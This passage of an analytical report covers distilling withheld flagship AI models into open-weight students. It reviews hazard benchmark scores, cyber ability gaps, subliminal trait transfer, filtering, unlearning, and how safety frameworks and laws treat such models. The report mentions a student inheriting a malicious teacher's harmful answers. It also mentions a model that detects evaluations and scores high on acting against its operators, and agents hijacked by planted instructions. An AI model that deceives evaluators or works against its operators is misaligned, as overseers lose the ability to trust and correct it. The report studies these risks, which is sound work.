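| WMDP-Chem (multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry) | 80.5 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 10.4 | 84.2 |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 43.5 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 12.7 | 48.0 |
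| MBCT (molecular biology) | 50.6 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 12.9 | 58.9 |

Glimmer scores lower than Muse Spark on every test, by 8 points on average. Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards would be "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and released it only after adding refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users who might be threats. It rated Glimmer "moderate or lower". The difference matters because Meta can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers.

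It is hard to tell how much of this difference in rating comes from the scores in the table. Meta doesn't publish a score at which the risk becomes high. It also used a second set of tests, aimed at the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, but published figures from those tests only for Muse Spark and gave just the final rating for Glimmer.

Meta's main argument for releasing Glimmer is that other open models can already do as much. The table supports this. Gemma 4 31B scores higher than Glimmer on four of the six tests, and Kimi K3 scores higher on all six. Kimi K3 also beats Muse Spark on three. These comparisons make it hard to attribute Glimmer's hazardous knowledge to its teacher, since models of the same size that never learned from Muse Spark have about as much.

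Meta didn't test Glimmer separately for its cyber rating. It inferred the rating from Muse Spark 1.0 because it considered Glimmer "broadly weaker". This inference is less reassuring for hacking than for chemistry, because Glimmer was only 1.4 points behind on fixing software bugs. Muse Spark 1.0 was also weak at hacking for a flagship. It solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the next version "high risk" before safeguards, and its summary listed only loss of control as "moderate or lower". Glimmer's developers don't say which version was the teacher.

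### What multiple-choice tests miss

Recognising a right answer takes much less knowledge than producing one. Choosing between four options takes at most 2 bits of information, so a small student can do well on a multiple-choice test with only a rough memory of the subject.

The WMDP-Bio scores fit this. Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Spark and Kimi K3 all fall between 85.9 and 89.1, although the largest has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. Amazon's Nova Premier, a withheld model from 2025, scored 84, only two points above the weaker Nova Pro, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). A test on which nearly everyone gets the same score can't reveal much about what a student failed to inherit. On virology troubleshooting, where the same four models range from 37.0 to 49.7, Glimmer's shortfall is much clearer. (WMDP-Chem, also multiple-choice,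 does separate Glimmer from its teacher, so the format isn't the only factor.)

Amazon added a benchmark of open-ended questions for this reason. These questions require a model to work out which steps of a procedure depend on which others, which multiple-choice questions seldom test. Google asked its own flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process, and specialists judged the answers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports Google's conclusion that the model had not reached its critical level for CBRN. It also reports that the model's technical answers were accurate and detailed enough to potentially lower barriers for poorly resourced actors at several stages, which a percentage on a knowledge test would not have shown. Google's report on Gemma 3, published a few months earlier, describes no open-ended test of this kind.

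Most of these tests also leave out what a user could add after downloading the model, such as a search engine or further training. Refusals also lower a released model's score, so a low score doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### What OpenAI found in gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to measure what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, whose weights OpenAI kept. They also found that further training can remove an open model's refusals without much loss of ability.

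In biology, the strengthened gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. It beat o3 by one point on the exception, which covers knowledge that researchers rarely write down. On four external tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained well below human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

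OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" level in its safety framework in both fields, so the results supported releasing gpt-oss. But by then OpenAI was already treating another withheld model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The study shows that gpt-oss stayed below o3, but not how far it was from OpenAI's strongest withheld model.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from other companies. It was usually the most capable in biology, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. On the SecureBio tests, the strengthened version scored about 3 to 5 points above a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 that could browse the web. The other open models did not get the same extra training, so the true difference is probably smaller. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

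Google, Meta and OpenAI all rely on comparing a new model with what is already available, but this comparison has a weakness when many developers use it. Each release raises the baseline for the next developer, so a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a lot. The comparison is a fair way for one developer to judge whether its model makes things worse, but it doesn't limit the total risk from open models over time.

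This study is best read as a comparison between gpt-oss, an open model, and o3, its withheld sibling. It is not clean evidence on distillation, because OpenAI hasn't said that o3 taught gpt-oss. The launch announcement in August 2025 said that training used techniques informed by OpenAI's most advanced internal models, including o3. Like Google's phrase about Gemma and Gemini, that wording could describe training that used none of those models' outputs. The study did use o3 to write some of the data for extra training in biology, but this came after gpt-oss's normal training and doesn't make o3 its teacher.

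### Kimi K3 and the gap in cyber ability

Kimi K3 is the opposite case, an open model that may have learned from another company's withheld one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the limits on what a small student can store hardly apply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that K3 typically matches or trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on general benchmarks, though he noticed some brittleness.

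Its hacking ability is much further behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July 2026. The results published by CAISI (2026) come mainly from two tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with a 32-step route that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

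| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 still completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own, but they call the assessment preliminary. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

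The two institutes didn't compare these results with Kimi K3's general scores or suggest a cause, but The Decoder did both. It reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. If he is right, The Decoder suggests, Moonshot's training data would have a gap, because Anthropic's service blocks advanced requests about computer attacks. Answers collected from it would cover programming and general knowledge but contain little about exploits. The American models got their high scores with those safeguards switched off, so they showed abilities that an outside customer could not have copied.

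This fits heavy distillation because a student learns only what its training text contains, and this text would predictably lack hacking material. But other explanations fit too. Open models were behind in hacking before anyone accused Moonshot. AISI (2026) had already measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. It considers the gains in hacking ability from two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some of the largest it has seen. A developer that had distilled nothing would also have fallen behind after such gains. Moonshot may also have tuned Kimi K3 for the benchmarks that companies usually publish, which would make its general scores look better than its ability.

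Results in chemistry and biology count somewhat against the blocked-answers explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 refused so often on Meta's six tests in these subjects that Meta couldn't report its scores. If refusals left gaps in Kimi K3's training, we would expect a gap here too, yet Kimi K3 does about as well as Muse Spark on these tests. Kimi K3 may have learned these subjects from ordinary scientific text, which is far more plentiful than worked examples of new exploits, so the explanation could still hold for hacking. Only Moonshot's training data, or records of what the company collected from Anthropic, could settle the question.

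### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le found that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers repeated this with a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student of this teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while the original model never did.

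The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which according to the team started from the same initial weights.

A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training on some trait has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's (using squared error as the loss) changes the student's weights by

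$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product can't be negative, which means that the student's weights never move away from the teacher's change, and usually move partly towards it, whatever the input was. Number sequences work as well as text about owls. If the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer $J\delta$ for a shared $J$, so the student's step has no particular relation to $\delta$.

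By this reasoning, the flagship-to-student releases should be fairly safe from hidden transfer. Maverick and Glimmer have different shapes from their teachers, so they can't share starting weights with them, and the same is very likely true of Gemma 3. DeepSeek's students began as Qwen and Llama models. Hidden transfer is more likely when a company trains a new version of a model on text written by an earlier version. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned the model that became R1 on examples from an earlier checkpoint. Both models came from V3-Base.

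A student that learns to match its teacher's probabilities over trillions of tokens will copy any habit that shows up in those probabilities, whatever weights it started from. Glimmer's teacher, Muse Spark, has two habits worth checking for in Glimmer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark had a higher rate of recognising that it was being evaluated than any model Apollo had tested before. In a test of whether a model will act against its operators' interests, Muse Spark scored 47.7, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 (lower is better). Meta's model card for Glimmer gives no score for either habit.

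The card does report two tests of behaviour. One measures how often a model reveals private information that it should have withheld. Glimmer did so in 26% of cases, Gemma 4 31B in 12% and Qwen3.6 27B in 53%. The other measures how often instructions planted in a document hijack an agent, which happened 28% of the time with Glimmer, 26% with Gemma and 40% with Qwen. Glimmer ranked between the other two on both tests, even though Meta trained it specifically on privacy with answers from Muse Spark.

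### Refusals in the R1 students and a test of censorship

Distillation teaches a student to refuse harmful requests only if the training text includes refusals. DeepSeek's text was mostly mathematics and programming, so it had few. Kaiwen Zhou, Chengzhi Liu and colleagues, in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), compared R1 distilled models with the safety-trained models they had started from and found that distillation had made them less safe and had removed refusals they already had. They also found that a model's harmful answers became more harmful as its reasoning improved.

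The drop in refusals is probably due more to fine-tuning itself than to R1. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and DeepSeek's dataset was large. A researcher could separate the two causes by fine-tuning the same base model on equally long mathematics solutions from a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests. If refusals dropped just as much, the cause would not be how R1 itself handles harmful requests.

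Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI with exploit development, which Anthropic's service would have blocked. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, it didn't pick up Claude's caution. This is unsurprising, because anyone collecting useful answers has a reason to discard refusals.

In July 2026 the American company CTGT tested whether a different kind of refusal passes to the student. Chinese models often avoid or soften answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, and some American companies worry that their own models will do the same if trained on Chinese models' text. For *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on the financial reasoning of DeepSeek V4 Flash. They asked the teacher, the student and the original gpt-oss-120b about 76 pairs of political topics. Each pair matched a subject sensitive in China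 with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score on China-sensitive questions | Score on matched questions | Average gap over valid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untouched | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
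| gpt-oss-120b, trained on V4 Flash's finance answers | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The teacher censored heavily, but the student censored no more than before. The matching is useful because it distinguishes a model that avoids one country's difficult subjects from one that avoids difficult subjects in general. Yu and colleagues also ran the teacher on their own machines so that no hosting company's filters could affect its answers.

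But CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer, since it develops and promotes finance models of this kind, and no outside group appears to have repeated the work. It has published the prompts, scoring rubric and code, so repeating it should be easy. The setup also made transfer unlikely. Financial reasoning gives a teacher few chances to show what it avoids, and the two models come from different companies, so subliminal learning shouldn't occur either. The result supports distilling a narrow skill from a censored teacher, but a student trained on DeepSeek's answers about history might turn out differently.

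### Filtering the student's text

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a student by removing it from the training text. Google filtered Gemma's pre-training data, mainly to reduce harmful output. OpenAI went further for gpt-oss, removing text on dangerous biology and halving the data from several other biology-related datasets.

Wallace and colleagues found that halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, a withheld model of similar general ability, was trained without the halving. Once neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology questions. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may differ in other ways, but it suggests that halving the data on a subject leaves plenty for a large model to learn from.

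Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing nearly all text that could serve as a proxy for biological threats. The models did poorly on hazardous biology and showed no clear loss elsewhere. This gap in their knowledge withstood further training more than ten times better than safeguards added after pre-training. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does little against a user who has a search tool.

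Distillation makes it harder to keep hazardous knowledge from the student by filtering its training text, because the teacher may contain knowledge that the filtered text leaves out. This should matter little in pre-training, since removing a subject from the text also removes most of the passages where the teacher's outputs would convey it. But text written by the teacher can reintroduce the subject, so a developer would have to filter that too.

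### Removing knowledge before distillation

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model, usually by more training. It tends to suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back. That makes it a weak safeguard for an open-weight model.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The student acquired the abilities the researchers wanted to keep, and the removed ones were much harder to bring back than in the teacher. Unlearning changes the teacher's outputs but leaves traces of the old knowledge in its weights. The student learns only from the outputs, so it does not receive those traces.

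Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to a copy of the teacher's weights and distilling the teacher into the damaged copy. More noise makes the removal last longer but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model that had never seen the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pre-training data as unwanted. These results come from small synthetic tasks. The method also helped on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, but nobody has shown that it works for a model the size of Muse Glimmer.

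A developer with a withheld flagship is well placed to use this, since it already plans to train a new, smaller model on the flagship's outputs. It could apply unlearning to a private copy of the flagship and use that copy as the teacher. This would help more in pre-training Gemma or Glimmer than it would have helped DeepSeek, whose students already had the knowledge they gained when Alibaba and Meta pre-trained them.

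Codistillation makes this harder, however, because Meta recorded Glimmer's soft targets before Muse Spark was finished and could have hazardous knowledge removed. For Glimmer to benefit, Meta would have to either run the cleaned teacher over the text again, which requires the forward passes that codistillation saves, or filter Muse Spark's own pre-training data, which would weaken the flagship too.

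## How safety frameworks and laws treat a distilled open model

Google didn't run its in-depth tests for dangerous abilities on Gemma 3. It relied mostly on a rule of thumb from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". Google applied this rule even though the report, in the same passage, describes publishing weights as irreversible and requiring rigorous assessment.

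### What the rule assumes

Suppose a developer has set a limit $\theta_h$ for each hazard $h$, such as help with a biological weapon, above which it would not publish a model's weights. The rule clears a student $S$ on the strength of tests on its teacher $T$ if, for every hazard,

$$C_h(S^{+}) \;\le\; C_h(T^{+}) \;\approx\; \widehat{C}_h(T) \;<\; \theta_h$$

$C_h$ is a model's ability on that hazard. $S^{+}$ is the student after everything that users might do to the downloaded weights, and $T^{+}$ is the teacher with its safeguards off and the same additions. $\widehat{C}_h(T)$ is the score the developer measured. (The stronger model need not be the teacher, but a withheld flagship is usually the model its developer has tested most.)

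The student has to be no more capable than the teacher in any hazardous area. The evidence mostly supports this for weapons, since Muse Glimmer scored below Muse Spark on all six of Meta's chemistry and biology tests. But a student can outperform its teacher on a narrow skill that it practises more. Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat its teacher on olympiad mathematics, and a small model given a lot of reinforcement learning on hacking exercises might beat its teacher at hacking.

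Which model is "more capable" also depends on the test. In Google's own results, Gemini 1.5 Flash beats Gemma 3 27B on graduate-level science questions, 51.0 to 42.4, but Gemma 3 is slightly ahead on factual recall, 10.0 to 8.6. The Gemma 3 team doesn't name the stronger model its assurance relies on, so outsiders can't check how that model compares with Gemma 3 on any hazard.

The developer must also have measured the teacher without its safeguards. A flagship may be safe to offer as a service because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because refusals, monitoring and account bans keep users from exploiting an ability it has. Only the first reason is evidence about the student's safety, because the student's users can train away refusals and nobody monitors them. Meta judged Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, so the rule could not have cleared Glimmer in those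 fields, and Meta tested Glimmer directly.

Changes that users make after release are the hardest to account for. In an invented example, the limit on a hazard test is 60, the teacher scores 50 without safeguards and the student scores 42. If outsiders add 5 points by further training, the student reaches 47 and stays under the limit. If they add 20, it reaches 62 and exceeds the limit, even though the teacher passed and the original student was weaker. The teacher's score doesn't cover this case because the teacher was tested without further training. A developer could give the teacher the same hostile training before the test, as OpenAI did with the released model in the case of gpt-oss, but that is expensive. The student also stays in circulation while tools and training methods improve, and a test on release day can't measure the effect of later improvements.

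The rule still makes sense when the teacher is far below the limit. Small models store less of the specialist knowledge that weapons work needs, and gpt-oss stayed below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's biology tests even after malicious fine-tuning. In-depth testing also takes specialists and time. Gemma 3 came in four sizes, and a developer will probably learn more from one thorough evaluation of its flagship than from four shallow ones.

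Later evidence also supports the Gemma 3 decision. If Google was right that the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical level for CBRN weapons, Gemma 3 was very unlikely to have done so. Google also ran its CBRN knowledge test on Gemma 3 rather than relying on the rule alone.

The margin below the limit is shrinking, since Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could lower some of the barriers to a weapons project. If a flagship would exceed the limit without its safeguards, the developer can't use the rule to clear any of its students and has to test each one.

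### Google DeepMind's framework

Safety frameworks are the rules that developers publish for testing models and deciding on release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. At these levels, a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

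The framework doesn't mention distillation. How it treats a student therefore depends on its general definitions.

Google must assess a new frontier model against these levels before releasing it outside the company. The framework defines frontier models as those whose general reasoning and agentic abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models, so a Gemma model that is well behind Gemini falls outside the definition. Google "may" also check whether a non-frontier model needs the full assessment, but it doesn't have to. The check can draw on the model's size, benchmark scores and provenance, and a teacher might count only under provenance.

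The framework also treats two versions as the same model if their base abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A Gemma model pre-trained from scratch has its own run, so it is presumably a new model, even if that run trained it to match a Gemini model's probabilities. The teacher's test results and the duties attached to the teacher do not automatically carry over to it.

If an open model did reach a critical level, two requirements would apply, one of them on the security of its weights. For every misuse level, Google recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, which makes no sense when anyone can download them. The framework therefore also allows Google to release the weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

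The framework also requires safeguards to reduce the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level, and the open-release alternative doesn't remove this requirement. Most of the safeguards it lists, including monitoring, account moderation and user verification, work only while Google runs the model. Safety training stays in the released weights, but the framework acknowledges that people may be able to remove it. The remaining argument would be that other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, so one more adds little risk. The framework explicitly accepts this argument, although every open release makes it easier to use.

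A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update's stronger security standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. For example, the framework gives no criteria for weighing benefits against risks under its open-release alternative.

### Is withholding the teacher a safeguard?

Withholding the teacher's weights counts in its favour under Google's framework, which treats protecting the weights as a mitigation. The framework also lets Google consider how widely it deploys a model, since a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one.

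Google's framework gives a published student no credit for having a withheld teacher, which is reasonable because withholding the teacher does not make the student safer. However, the security rules protect only the teacher's weights, not what a student learns from the teacher's outputs. Google could keep a dangerous flagship under tight security, train a student on its output probabilities, publish the student and still meet every security requirement for the flagship. Tests could check whether the student had gained any dangerous ability, but the framework makes them optional for weaker models.

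According to the technology site Verdict, Meta says it evaluated Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and assessed it for open-weight release in all relevant categories. In practice, Meta tested chemistry and biology directly but carried over the cyber rating from Muse Spark 1.0, which is the same approach as the Gemma rule.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that before opening versions of its new models, Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and ensure that the open versions added no new level of safety risk. The second aim is again a comparison with what is already public. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards were applied, yet it later opened version 1.2, even though users can try to undo the extra safety training. Meta evidently didn't regard withholding as a lasting safeguard.

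### The European version of the rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a more careful version of Google's rule. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google signed it that year and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

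Under the code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
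- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or conditions of use would foreseeably increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, though the developer still has to run its own tests.

Google's rule requires only that the comparison model be stronger. The code also covers safeguards and conditions of use, and an open student differs from a withheld teacher in both. Glimmer would pass the benchmark condition against Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, but anyone can retrain Glimmer, while in August only Meta could retrain Muse Spark, so the comparison fails on a natural reading of the code. An earlier open model would be a better reference, provided the developer knew enough about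 it.

The code's stricter test rarely applies to the students discussed here, though, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk only above $10^{25}$ training operations.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million.

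The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent abilities. This covers training on the larger model's written answers as well as on its probabilities. But the phrase "similar or equivalent" is open to dispute. A developer could argue that its student is not similar to the teacher because it answers a quarter as many factual questions, and a court would have to decide.

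A company covered by the bill would have had to publish a safety protocol for the student, and could not have released the student if that would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol would also have had to describe how the company tested whether a frontier model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk. Since a distilled student could count as a frontier model, developers would have had to examine a flagship as a potential teacher. Neither Google's framework nor the EU's rule requires this.

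Even so, the clause would have caught few of the known cases:

- **DeepSeek's R1 students** would have been outside it. R1 cost little more than $6 million to train, including its base model, so the teacher was far below the $100 million line.
- **Llama 4 Maverick** would probably have been outside it too. Behemoth's pre-training took roughly $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about half of what the bill required of a teacher. Maverick's own cost was close to the line. Its 2.38 million GPU-hours come to $4.8 million at $2 an hour, and would pass $5 million at a little over $2.10.
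- **Gemma 3** is impossible for an outsider to place, since Google hasn't named the teacher.

The duties also applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's flagship would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. The distillation clause was aimed at large developers that distil their own models.

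Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the distillation clause, the $100 million cost test and the ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection applies to the whole bill and doesn't show that anyone objected specifically to covering student models.

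The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to a preceding model. A student with its own weights is not a modified copy of its teacher, so the teacher's training operations presumably don't count towards the student's total. For one of DeepSeek's students, the preceding model would be Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, not the teacher, R1.

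### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and defines a frontier model almost the same way as New York's. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but only for its frontier models. Google and Meta easily exceed that revenue, but their small open models were trained with too little computing to count as frontier models.

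Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer of a covered model therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to another open model that gives them too. Google and Meta rely on that comparison when they release Gemma and Glimmer, and they can do so because these student models are too small for the laws to cover.

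In *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI laws, the legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that additional legislation may then be needed. For now, the law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations make it harder to bring back a distillation clause. Outsiders can estimate a model's training operations from its size and the number of tokens it was trained on, but they can't tell whether Gemma 4 had a teacher.

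An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. This provision would also have missed distilled students, because they don't start from their teachers' weights.

### Why a compute threshold can miss a student

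Legislators use the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's ability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Distillation weakens this link because a student gets part of its ability from computation its developer used to train the teacher, while the threshold counts only the computation used to train the student.

The estimates below use the same rule of thumb as those for Behemoth and cover only pre-training. The estimates for Glimmer assume 15 trillion tokens and a teacher shaped like Muse Spark Open.

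| Model | Operations to train it | Operations to run the teacher over the same text | Increase in training needed to reach $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | 44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 45 times |
| Muse Glimmer | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 times |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (teacher) | 5 × 10²⁵ | None | 2 times |

The students fall far below the American threshold mainly because small models take little compute to train, with or without a teacher. In Google's tests for Gemma 2, a distilled model predicted text as well as an ordinary one two and a half times its size. Even if the threshold were lowered by that factor, every student in the table would still be below it by a factor of at least 14.

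The teachers' training may also have used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. If Muse Spark has 42 billion active parameters, its pre-training would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach that total, far more than Meta has reported for any of its other models. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the total, and Meta hasn't said how much computation that took.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and its method of counting is broader. The AI Act's recitals include "synthetic data generation" in a model's training computation, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines do the same. So if a teacher writes training text for a student, the compute used to write it counts toward the student's total.

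The EU's method counts the compute used to run the teacher, but not the far larger amount used to train it. For text, running the teacher adds very little. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's dataset would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, one thirty-thousandth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek discarded many other answers, but generating even a hundred times as much text would reach less than 1% of the threshold.

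Whether the teacher's compute counts could matter a great deal when a student trains on the teacher's probabilities. Maverick's own training and a full set of separate Behemoth passes would total $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, above the $10^{25}$ threshold. Meta avoided most of those passes by reusing the ones from Behemoth's pre-training. If only the separate passes count, Maverick stays below the threshold even if nearly half its data was new. It is also unclear whether scoring existing text counts as generating synthetic data. The same student could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on when the developer ran the teacher and how a regulator interprets "synthetic data".

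The threshold excludes small models partly by design, because California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Like Google's rule, the state laws rely on scrutiny of the strongest models to cover the weaker ones, and they have the same weakness. A developer can comply by describing how its safeguards contain a dangerous flagship, while a student model without those safeguards falls outside the law.

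### The dispute over distillation by outsiders

The most prominent US argument about distillation in 2026 has been about companies copying other companies' models, which these rules do little to address. Besides the lobbying that Ars Technica reported, it has centred on Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Sceptics have questioned the timing. Pre-training a model as large as Kimi K3 takes so long that, if the two releases were close together, Fable's answers could not have been used for most of it. They could still have been used for fine-tuning at the end, since DeepSeek needed only 5,000 GPU-hours to write its 800,000 examples. In July, an industry letter defended distillation. The method is ordinary, and Microsoft used it openly when it trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. According to Fortune, Meta's Mark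 Zuckerberg argued in August that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and he urged Washington to support American open models against Chinese ones. A ban on distillation itself would also affect Gemma and Glimmer, so any workable rule would have to depend on whether the teacher's owner had given permission.
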